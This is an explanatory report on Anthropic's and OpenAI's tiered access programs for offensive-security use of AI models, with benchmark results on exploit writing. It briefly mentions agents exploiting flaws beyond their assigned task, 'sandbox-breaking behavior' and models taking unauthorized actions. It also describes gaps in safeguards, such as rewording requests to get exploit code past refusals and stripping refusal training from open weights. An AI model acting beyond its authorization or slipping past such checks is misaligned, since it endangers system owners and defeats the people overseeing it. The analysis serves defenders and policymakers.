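Project Glasswing gave selected organizations Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the Cyber Verification Program took applications for Opus and Sonnet. Glasswing began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, who used the model to scan their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, from more than 15 countries. They included power, water and healthcare organizations, along with many vendors whose code other organizations rely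 on. Each of the new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic chose partners whose code could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion is good for deciding whose software to secure first but poor for deciding who should have offensive tools, because the maintainer of a widely used library may have no red team and no reason to attack anything.

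Anthropic also thought a hand-picked group would be too small, because hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) promised Mythos-class models to more vetted users through a broader verification program. In the meantime, Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code but could not prompt it.

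### The three access tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged the two programs. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three access tiers, all of which include its most capable models. The table follows the early December version of the program's help article, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
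| Work covered | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, vulnerability triage and validation | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, adversary emulation, offensive tool development, exploit development | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
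| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access is fairly easy to get. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations supply their registration details. Both describe their security work. Open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Organizations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the credentials that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer accepts long-lived keys.

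Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A company's own red team must prove that the company runs a security program, for example with an independent audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its lead, and show its competence through certifications, published work or a redacted test report. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Government red teams face similar requirements but don't have to prove that they have a security program.

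A penetration testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. All Red Team organizations must attest that they use company accounts and devices, control outbound network traffic and run background checks.

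Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. Applicants must show that they have permission to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank transfer infrastructure, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access.

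The October article also gives reasons for turning organizations away. Anthropic considers whether capabilities might be diverted to someone else and whether someone could compel an organization to share its access. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Most of these checks establish who the applicant is and how well it protects its accounts, and only some concern permission to attack a particular system. An in-house red team promises once, when it applies, that every test will have approval. A testing firm can qualify with a vulnerability credit, which is evidence of skill but not of permission. To work for clients, it also needs Anthropic's approval for each service it offers. For a managed service, Anthropic asks how the service runs and which company officer will sign off, and the client may receive only finished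 work that the firm's staff have reviewed. These conditions keep clients from using the model themselves, but they don't involve checking each client's contract.

### What the new tiers changed for existing members

The new structure is stricter for some users. Under the September letter, basic penetration testing was dual-use work that the old program could unblock with its single level of access. It now requires Red Team Access, which individuals and organizations on Anthropic's smaller plans cannot get. Existing members keep their settings on older models, so the change affects them only when they move to newer ones.

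Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for the models they already used. New applicants have to show that they test critical systems and that Red Team Access is too restrictive for them. Anthropic chose Glasswing members for the importance of their software, so some of the organizations with the fewest restrictions may have little need for offensive capabilities at that level.

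The three tiers were still in place in December. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to people who protect the industrial systems behind power, water and transport. A month later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced upgrades to both models, and Mythos 5.2 became available in every tier.

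Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the public version, still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, the reduction came from blocking fewer harmless requests.

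By December, Anthropic was also accepting applications from companies that build defensive products on its models, if their customers couldn't direct the model or see its raw output. It was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

### From techniques to effects

The activities Anthropic named as off limits to approved users in July and September were mostly techniques and tools. The list it now applies to every tier is mainly of effects: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which stop a system from responding), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also includes any request in which the user states malicious intent. Command and control is not on the list, and neither are malware development or defense evasion, which Anthropic had prohibited on Fable 5.

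Banning harmful effects makes sense for users who work with permission. A server that directs implants does no harm to a client who has asked for a realistic test, but destroying all the client's data would be a disaster even if the contract allowed it.

How much Anthropic has unlocked is less clear. The long July list governed a public model. For approved users of Opus and Sonnet, the help article and the letter list only three barred activities. They use the same category name as the Fable 5 list, so Anthropic probably barred these users from the other prohibited items too, but that is an inference. Approved users could already do exploitation and offensive tool development in July, and Red Team Access extended this work to Mythos-class models.

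Anthropic may still prohibit a technique that is missing from the new list, because it presents the entries as examples and the usage policy still applies in full. Anthropic also reserves research into "the highest-severity techniques" for Specialized Access without identifying them, so the Red Team tier still has some limits on techniques.

Even so, Red Team Access probably allows command and control, because the tier covers adversary emulation, which usually depends on implants and control servers. Anthropic's test of multistage attacks also supports this reading, since no Red Team trial was blocked.

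In September, Anthropic still blocked ransomware development. In October, according to Help Net Security, real-time blocks in the Red Team tier applied to deploying ransomware. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the announcement, also refers to deployment. Some red teams need code for harmless imitations of ransomware, which they run to test whether a client would detect the real thing. If Anthropic deliberately chose "deployment" over "development", the model may now write that code for them. But the evidence for this wording is a paraphrase and a translation, and a classifier might still block the code as preparation for extortion.

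The table separates what Anthropic lists for each of the five tasks from what remains uncertain.

| Task | What the tiers include | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | Vulnerability triage and validation, and independent bug bounty research, from Defense Access up | Whether any block on hard-to-find flaws remains |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | Vulnerability validation, from Defense Access up | Where validation ends and exploit development begins |
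| Weaponized exploit chains | Exploit development, from Red Team Access up | Whether this covers complete, reliable chains |
| Malware development | Offensive tool development, from Red Team Access up | Whether implants and their control servers count as such tools |
| Autonomous operations | Authorized penetration testing, from Red Team Access up | How far an agent may proceed without a person's approval |

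The uncertainty over whether Defense Access covers proofs of concept affects the most people. Researchers usually validate a flaw by triggering it, which suggests that this tier covers a minimal proof. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* lists validating exploits under Red Team Access. Independent bug bounty hunters can't apply for that tier, so the model may analyze a flaw for them but not produce the demonstration a maintainer wants.

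Effects are also harder to block than techniques. A classifier can often recognize the code for a control server, but it can't determine whether the server controls a client's machines or a victim's. Extortion may begin only after the model has finished. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on monitoring, which is why the program requires data retention. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default retention period as 30 days, although some customers are exempt. By default, the program also requires human review of automated safety flags.

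The list of effects has gaps too. It doesn't cover quietly stealing a company's files, the purpose of most espionage, because this destroys nothing and need not involve extortion. Anthropic's usage policy forbids unauthorized intrusions, but the earlier block on mass exfiltration targeted the theft itself. The list also bars some work that system owners want. Companies pay testers to overload their systems to see whether they stay up, and the ban on denial-of-service attacks has no stated exception for this.

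### Bans and blocks in the Specialized tier

Reports differ on how much the Specialized tier restricts. Help Net Security says it has the fewest cybersecurity blocks, while Punto Informatico says it removes almost all restrictions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) treats a test of Opus 5.5 with no safeguards as a test of this tier.

These reports can be true even though Anthropic bans some activities in every tier. Anthropic writes that it "prohibits" those activities, which doesn't mean its classifiers block them in real time. ETV Bharat's comparison probably overstates these users' freedom, because Anthropic warns that users in every tier, including the one with the fewest blocks, may meet refusals and classifier blocks even on permitted work.

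The difference between a ban and a block matters most when the target controls physical equipment. A Specialized user may test a power grid's control system but may not damage anything. The same command might be harmless on a test installation and cut off electricity on a live one, and a classifier given only the command can't distinguish the two cases. Blocking every such command would defeat the purpose of the tier, so Anthropic has to depend largely on the tester's judgment. Its review with the US government reduces the chance that the tester intends harm, but does much less to prevent mistakes by the tester or an agent working for them.

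## The rules of OpenAI, Google and other developers

OpenAI also sorts its security users into levels, but it changes the model itself as well as the safeguards around it. Customers at its highest level use models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, while Anthropic mostly lifts blocks on models it already offers. OpenAI rearranged and renamed its levels several times in 2026, so the same task can appear under different headings a few months apart.

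### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's models improved quickly in late 2025 at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that success rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside a stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The pilot gave more help to users whose identity and trustworthiness OpenAI had checked.

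OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a maintainer or an attacker. Restrictions that treated both alike had hindered honest work, so OpenAI wanted to consider who was asking. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. OpenAI also had reason to move early because it expected other developers to offer models with similar skills soon, including some that anyone could download.

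OpenAI said in the announcement that even trusted users may not exfiltrate data, create or deploy malware, or conduct destructive or unauthorized testing. It did not say which users could do which tasks.

GPT-5.4-Cyber followed in April. Claw Times, citing MacRumors, reports that OpenAI released it in tiers and credits it with helping to fix more than 3,000 vulnerabilities. The figure suggests that members used the model to find and repair flaws, but it doesn't show how far they could go in writing exploits.

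By June, OpenAI had assigned types of work to each of three access levels for its next model, GPT-5.5. In August, it introduced two tiers under Daybreak, its program for defenders. The table shows which of the five tasks match the work OpenAI lists for each level.

| Level | Work OpenAI lists | Closest of the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary access (June) | Threat modeling, secure code review, patching, general defense | Vulnerability discovery, as part of code review |
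| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access (June) | Vulnerability triage and validation, malware analysis, detection engineering, patch validation | Vulnerability discovery, and probably proofs of concept |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (June) | Red teaming, penetration testing, exploit development, threat hunting | Proofs of concept, exploit chains, authorized operations |
| Daybreak Blue (August) | Vulnerability discovery, secure code review, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | Vulnerability discovery, with proofs of concept unclear |
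| Daybreak Red (August) | Vulnerability research, exploit validation, penetration testing, red teaming | Vulnerability discovery, proofs of concept, exploit chains, authorized operations |

None of the levels lists malware development. OpenAI's June help article places malware analysis at the middle level, but also includes it in the riskier work for which a defender might need GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI expected the middle level to cover the vast majority of legitimate defensive work.

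### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI's refusal test includes two vetted tiers. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, lifts the screening but not the refusal training, so GPT-5.6 Sol still declines some requests, such as penetration testing on production systems. Daybreak Red, the higher tier, uses GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find zero-days and develop exploit chains, so Red clearly offers weaponized chains.

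OpenAI says both tiers accept individuals as well as organizations. Red requires separate approval, and developers reach it through an alias, a fixed name that OpenAI can point at a newer model. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* listed GPT-5.6-Cyber as the default model behind that name. An alias lets OpenAI upgrade a whole tier without asking customers to change their software, but it also means that approved customers can get a more capable model than the one available when OpenAI approved them.

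It is unclear how far a Blue user can go beyond finding a flaw. SiliconANGLE reports that Blue does not support determining whether a newly discovered vulnerability is exploitable, which OpenAI reserves for Red. OpenAI does direct exploit development to Red, but it has also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access on tasks that require exploits. One test called for proofs of concept with the greatest possible impact. In another, models had to turn V8 flaws into full exploits, and Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the test's standard setting.

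Yet Sol with Blue access refused nearly everything in the refusal test. The results may differ because a request to get past a login sounds like an attack, while a benchmark presents a contained exercise on a known flaw. If so, what Blue users can get depends partly on how they describe their work. A persistent Blue user could probably get some exploit code that OpenAI intended for Red, and OpenAI would have to rely on its account checks and monitoring to deal with misuse.

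In August, OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers who use Codex, its programming tool, to switch from full access to auto-review. In this mode, a separate check evaluates any of the agent's actions that need extra permissions and can block those that risk serious destruction. Customers can adapt the review policy to their own work. OpenAI did not require auto-review, so a Red customer could still have run an agent without it.

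### What stays forbidden

In June, OpenAI required Trusted Access users to accept a Cyber Abuse Policy, which defines abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The definition includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorization or beyond the authorization granted. It covers data theft even when the thief destroys nothing and demands no ransom. Anthropic's October list of prohibited effects omits such theft, leaving it to the company's general usage policy.

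The policy is less clear about malware. In February, OpenAI prohibited creating malware, apparently without an exception for red teams. Under the June definition, an implant that a tester writes for a consenting client does not necessarily count as abuse. Tech-Now's *OpenAI Daybreak* (2026) says that the middle GPT-5.5 level still blocked malware and credential theft, but does not make clear what the highest level allowed.

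In February, OpenAI gave stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request. By August, it appears to have moved some way from that position. OpenAI tested four combinations of model and access by requesting a tool that collects passwords and cookies from a Mac. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber began to answer, and even the older GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. OpenAI published the answer to show that its new model was more useful to red teams. Red users can therefore get at least some code that works like malware, although OpenAI has not listed malware development as a permitted task.

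Data exfiltration raises a similar difficulty. A red team often has to show that an intruder could take data out of a network, which it can do harmlessly by moving a planted file. The February prohibition has no stated exception for this. The June policy would allow it if the client had agreed, because the tester would be acting within the granted authorization.

OpenAI also restricted how customers could share their access. In June, an approved organization could not resell its access, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. A security firm could test a client's systems with explicit permission, but the client could not prompt the model. Buying a contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. By November, *Daybreak*, the program's main page, invited partners to build OpenAI's cyber models into their own security products. Partners can therefore pass on some of the benefit by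 arrangement with OpenAI, so more people depend on one company's vetting.

### Government users

Governments and national cyber agencies use Daybreak too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the recipients of the company's cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI describes all this as authorized security work, including reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, validating vulnerabilities and testing fixes.

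Breaking into a foreign adversary's network does not fit that description. On their most natural reading, OpenAI's June terms also exclude it, because they limit Trusted Access to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorization to test or analyze, and an adversary would never give permission. However, the terms do not specify who must authorize the test, so an intelligence service could argue that its own country's law authorizes an intrusion. A clause requiring the network owner's permission would exclude offensive operations more securely. US export rules for intrusion software already use that wording.

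Military training makes the distinction harder to apply. OpenAI supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise organized by NATO's cyber defense center in which participants built and deployed AI agents for cyber operations. Human operators worked alongside the agents, and the exercise emphasized human oversight. OpenAI's account describes no attacks on anyone outside the exercise, so it fits the terms. But a developer cannot control whether participants later use the skills they learned for defense or attack.

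### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI decides how cautiously to release a whole model by measuring what it can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A Critical model could cause harm before release if someone steals it or if it acts outside its instructions during training.

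A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

- It can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

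The first condition corresponds roughly to weaponized exploit chains and the second to autonomous operations. Meeting either is enough, so a model can count as Critical before anyone has shown that it can conduct a whole intrusion. The words "many" and "without human intervention" limit what counts as Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High despite its two V8 zero-days, because its overall results did not reach the Critical threshold.

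The thresholds measure a model's capabilities and do not determine which tasks a vetted user may do. OpenAI offers exploit development in Red with a model rated High and, since November, with one rated Critical. The rating affects how strong the safeguards must be and how many people get access at first.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra's results and the Hugging Face break-in had made stronger safeguards more urgent.

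On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold. The evidence OpenAI described mainly concerned the first condition. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploit chains from them.

OpenAI identified two ways such a model could cause severe harm. A malicious user might get it to write exploits or run an attack, or the model might take unauthorized actions without any malicious user. The company judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra generally, but it first limited advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of alpha testers, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow.

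OpenAI did not set out a full argument for starting with a small group, but the break-even model suggests one. A more capable AI model gives abusers more uplift and makes a successful attack more harmful, so the developer can tolerate only a smaller share of abusers unless the benefit to defenders grows as fast. A developer can also examine a few testers more closely than thousands of members, and fix problems in the safeguards before more people depend on them. But defenders outside the group have to wait, even though OpenAI itself warns that they have little time to prepare.

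General users received a more cautious version. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first hinder legitimate work more than it intended in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt tasks unrelated to security. When the monitor for unauthorized behavior pauses a task, ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action, but a task running through the API stops.

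Astra also refuses a broader range of potentially risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI thus assigns some accounts to an informal level below ordinary access. The announcement doesn't explain how an account is rated higher risk or whether its owner can challenge the rating, and an automated system could plausibly flag a security researcher's ordinary questions as risky.

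### What Daybreak users can do with Astra now

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November, is the clearest route to Astra's offensive abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes it as a version of Astra trained to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help develop fixes. OpenAI rates it Critical. The company released it first to selected customers already in Daybreak Red and plans to extend it to the whole tier. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) attributes the limited release to concern that attackers could use the model to greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

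Selected Red customers can use an Astra model for vulnerability discovery, exploit development and authorized security testing. Controls still apply, including monitoring for actions outside the user's authorization, protection against stolen credentials and checks that block high-risk cyber assistance. OpenAI has not made clear which requests these checks block for Red customers, so approved testers may run into limits that don't appear in any list of permitted tasks.

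OpenAI promised in September that Daybreak Blue users would get access to Astra's advanced security functions after the alpha testers. It is unclear whether all Blue users have that access now, and whether it includes working exploits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers were still complaining about Blue's limits in November.

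Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes Daybreak Red Team, an autonomous testing product that OpenAI offers through an early-access program. It is separate from the similarly named Red tier. Its coordinated agents read a web application's source code, investigate possible attack paths and confirm vulnerabilities. After developers write a patch, the agents can check that it blocks the exploit. OpenAI says it uses isolated environments and a review system called Guardian to control which applications and endpoints the agents can reach.

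This arrangement addresses a weakness of the access tiers, which check a user once but leave most decisions about individual targets to that user. Technical limits on which systems an agent can reach also protect against its mistakes. These limits still depend on the customer naming the right targets, and a customer could direct the agents at someone else's application by falsely claiming to own it. Requiring source code makes this harder, at least if the code is private.

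### Why tiers fail on downloaded models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. These developers can set rules in the model's license, but they have almost no way to enforce access tiers.

OpenAI's controls would not reliably restrict a model that people can download. Identity checks and hardware keys protect an account on OpenAI's service, but someone running a downloaded copy needs no account. OpenAI screens and monitors requests on its own servers, where it can read them and stop a task. On a private computer, the user decides whether to run a classifier at all. An attestation could bind the first person who downloads the weights, but that person can pass a copy to someone who has not agreed to any terms.

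A model's refusal training is copied along with its weights, but people who have the weights can retrain the model. OpenAI did this to make GPT-5.6-Cyber. It had expertise that many attackers lack, but the result shows that a model can lose its refusals and keep the underlying skill. One person can also remove a model's refusals and share the result, so other attackers don't need to do the work themselves.

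A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't undo a mistake, because it can't recall copies or make anyone install a safer version. OpenAI, by contrast, can close the account of a Daybreak customer who abuses an exploit-writing model, and if someone finds a new way around the safeguards, it can improve them for everyone. An open-weight developer that wants to withhold a dangerous capability has to do so before release, either by keeping it out of the model or by keeping the weights private. It can offer tiers on a version that it hosts itself, but these restrict only the users who choose that version.

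The security researchers in TechCrunch's report argued for looser tiers, saying that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The argument has some merit, since a block on a hosted model doesn't stop those attackers, but defenders can download the same models. The case for loosening Blue is strongest where OpenAI's models are much better than the open ones and the extra ability helps defenders more than it helps an abuser with a Blue account. That is plausible for finding and confirming flaws, but much less plausible for attacking live systems.

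### How the companies compare

Google's reward rules for Chrome exploits cover reports about its own software, not what its AI models will do for a security tester. Google's rules for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and Gemini 4 Argon are unknown for all five tasks, so Google has a single row in the table.

The Anthropic rows follow the access tiers of October 2026. The OpenAI rows follow OpenAI's August tiers and stated prohibitions, but an approved user doesn't necessarily have GPT-6 Cyber. "Unclear" means that a company's documents can be read in more than one way, "not listed" means that they don't mention the task, and "not established" means that the rule is unknown.

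| Task | Developer | General users | Vetted defenders | Vetted offensive testers | Withheld from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | Anthropic | In their own source code | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| | OpenAI | As part of secure code review | Yes | Yes, including zero-days | Work without authorization |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | Anthropic | Blocked | Unclear | Yes | Not listed |
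| | OpenAI | Not listed | Unclear | Yes | Work without authorization |
| Weaponized exploit chains | Anthropic | Blocked | Not listed | Exploit development, with complete chains unclear | Not listed |
| | OpenAI | Mostly refused | Mostly refused | Yes | Work without authorization |
| Malware development | Anthropic | Blocked | Analysis only | Offensive tools, with implants unclear | Extortion, mass destruction |
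| | OpenAI | Prohibited | Analysis only | Unclear | Creation and deployment, under the February rules |
| Autonomous operations | Anthropic | Most steps blocked | Not listed | Authorized penetration testing, with degree of autonomy unclear | Mass destruction, denial of service, physical damage |
| | OpenAI | Refused on production systems | Refused on production systems | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming | Destructive or unauthorized testing |
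| All five tasks | Google | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Anthropic and OpenAI unlock offensive-security tasks in roughly the same order. Both let ordinary users look for flaws in their own code, offer more help to defenders after an identity check, and reserve exploit development and penetration testing for a higher tier. Both require permission for work on other people's systems, and both prohibit destructive acts even when a tester has permission to break in. Neither company settles how much of an exploit an ordinary defender may build to confirm a flaw, or whether a red team may have the model write an implant.

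OpenAI accepts approved individuals into Daybreak Red, which gives independent researchers a way to get help with exploits. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to organizations, so it has an employer to hold responsible and a security program to examine. A hardware key makes an individual hard to impersonate, but it doesn't show whether that person has a client.

The companies also release their strongest models differently. Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in every tier at once and varied what it blocked in each. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced functions to a few testers and GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, so approval for an OpenAI tier does not guarantee access to the newest model. OpenAI's approach limits the damage if a safeguard fails in the first weeks, but defenders outside the first group must use older models in the meantime.

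## What capability tests show for each task

The more the newest model can do that older models can't, the more defenders lose by waiting for it and the more an abuser would gain from it. Researchers and developers measure these abilities in controlled tests, where an agent attacks copies of real software or a simulated network. Most of the roughly fifteen such benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered in June 2026 measured exploit writing, so the evidence is uneven across the five tasks.

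### Vulnerability discovery

Several developers report scores on CyberGym when they release a model. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) draws its 1,507 flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs until they crash. In the main task, the agent receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, which often gives its approximate location, and must write an input that triggers the flaw (a proof of concept). Since the agent doesn't have to find the flaw unaided, a high score is better evidence that it can write proofs of concept than that it can discover flaws.

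The best score on this test in 2025 was about 20%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% when it could reason at length. In June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. These differences are too small to show much about which model is better. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague for anyone to identify the right flaw.

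CyberGym also has a harder setting that omits the description, so agents must find the flaw themselves. Wang and colleagues ran 2025 agents this way on 431 open-source projects, and the agents found 25 zero-days. So even much weaker models could find new flaws, but we can't calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained.

OpenAI measures how well models find flaws in large programs with SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 known flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 85.4% for Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added an agent to check whether each proof of concept used the intended flaw, because it had found that the public version of the test did not check this reliably. The test also includes only known flaws, so it does not directly measure whether a model can find flaws that everyone else has missed,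 which would be its most valuable discoveries.

### Proof-of-concept exploits

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) separates triggering a flaw from exploiting it. Each agent received the vulnerable V8 code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggered the flaw. An attacker working from a published fix is in much the same position.

The eight publicly available models tested reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw, and often crashed the program. They did best on a class of flaws in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. They rarely caused a crash with flaws in V8's optimizing compiler, like the one GPT-5.6-Cyber found. By May 2026, then, several models could produce a minimal proof of concept for a patched flaw, though not for every kind of flaw.

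Wang and colleagues' CyberGym paper cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. A model that does this in minutes saves those hours for a maintainer with a backlog of reports and also for an attacker, though the attacker still has most of the work to do after reproducing the flaw.

### Weaponized exploit chains

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of that remaining work a model can do. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but usually not the patch. It must turn that input into an exploit that runs code without permission. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

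The researchers verify success by placing a newly generated secret where only a working exploit can reach it. A second agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. For the main test, the researchers switch off standard defenses such as the V8 heap sandbox and the random placement of code in memory, and allow up to two hours per attempt. They then repeat the solved tasks with these defenses on.

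| Model | Solved with defenses off | Solved again with defenses on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 17% of the tasks, but some tasks use flaws that can't give an attacker control. The researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can, which would mean the model solved about 27% of the solvable tasks. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after half an hour.

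The defenses are worth having because they stopped most of the exploits, including all of those by the four weakest models. But 45 working exploits against defended software is a large number for an agent that had one attempt at each. The cost was also modest, with GPT-5.5 averaging $34.55 per attempt, or about $260 per success with defenses off, counting failed attempts.

Agents also reached the secret by exploiting flaws they had not been assigned. Mythos Preview did so 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times, in addition to their scored successes. Some agents noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one, and a few decided the assigned flaw was useless and searched for another. They may have remembered some of these flaws from old versions of the software. Even so, a developer that unlocks exploit writing but withholds advanced discovery may find the two hard to separate.

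ExploitBench is a harder test with fewer targets. It tests agents on 41 flaws in V8 with the ordinary defenses on, including the heap sandbox. The agent has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Automatic checks require the exploit to read or change random values in memory, so an agent can't pass by claiming success. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Among the public models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and only inside OpenAI's own programming tool.

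Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, count 21 flaws for Mythos Preview when they include runs in which the test prompted the model to keep working. They also describe an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended on luck. Reliability is valuable because an attacker may get only one try. Lee had once discussed the exploit's technique with the author of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

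Neither benchmark shows that a model can take over an ordinary user's computer. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser sandbox. ExploitGym does not cover Windows, iOS or Android. Anthropic also ran its own models on both benchmarks. Lee and Brumley verified the ExploitBench results, but on ExploitGym only an agent using another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's attempts. When the researchers compared that agent's judgments with those of human experts on 58 attempts, the agent disagreed twice, both times accepting an exploit of the wrong flaw, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

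For some targets, an attacker needs only a working exploit. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and anyone who exploits one can take the money directly. Cheng and colleagues had models attack local copies of 12 contracts that thieves had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra

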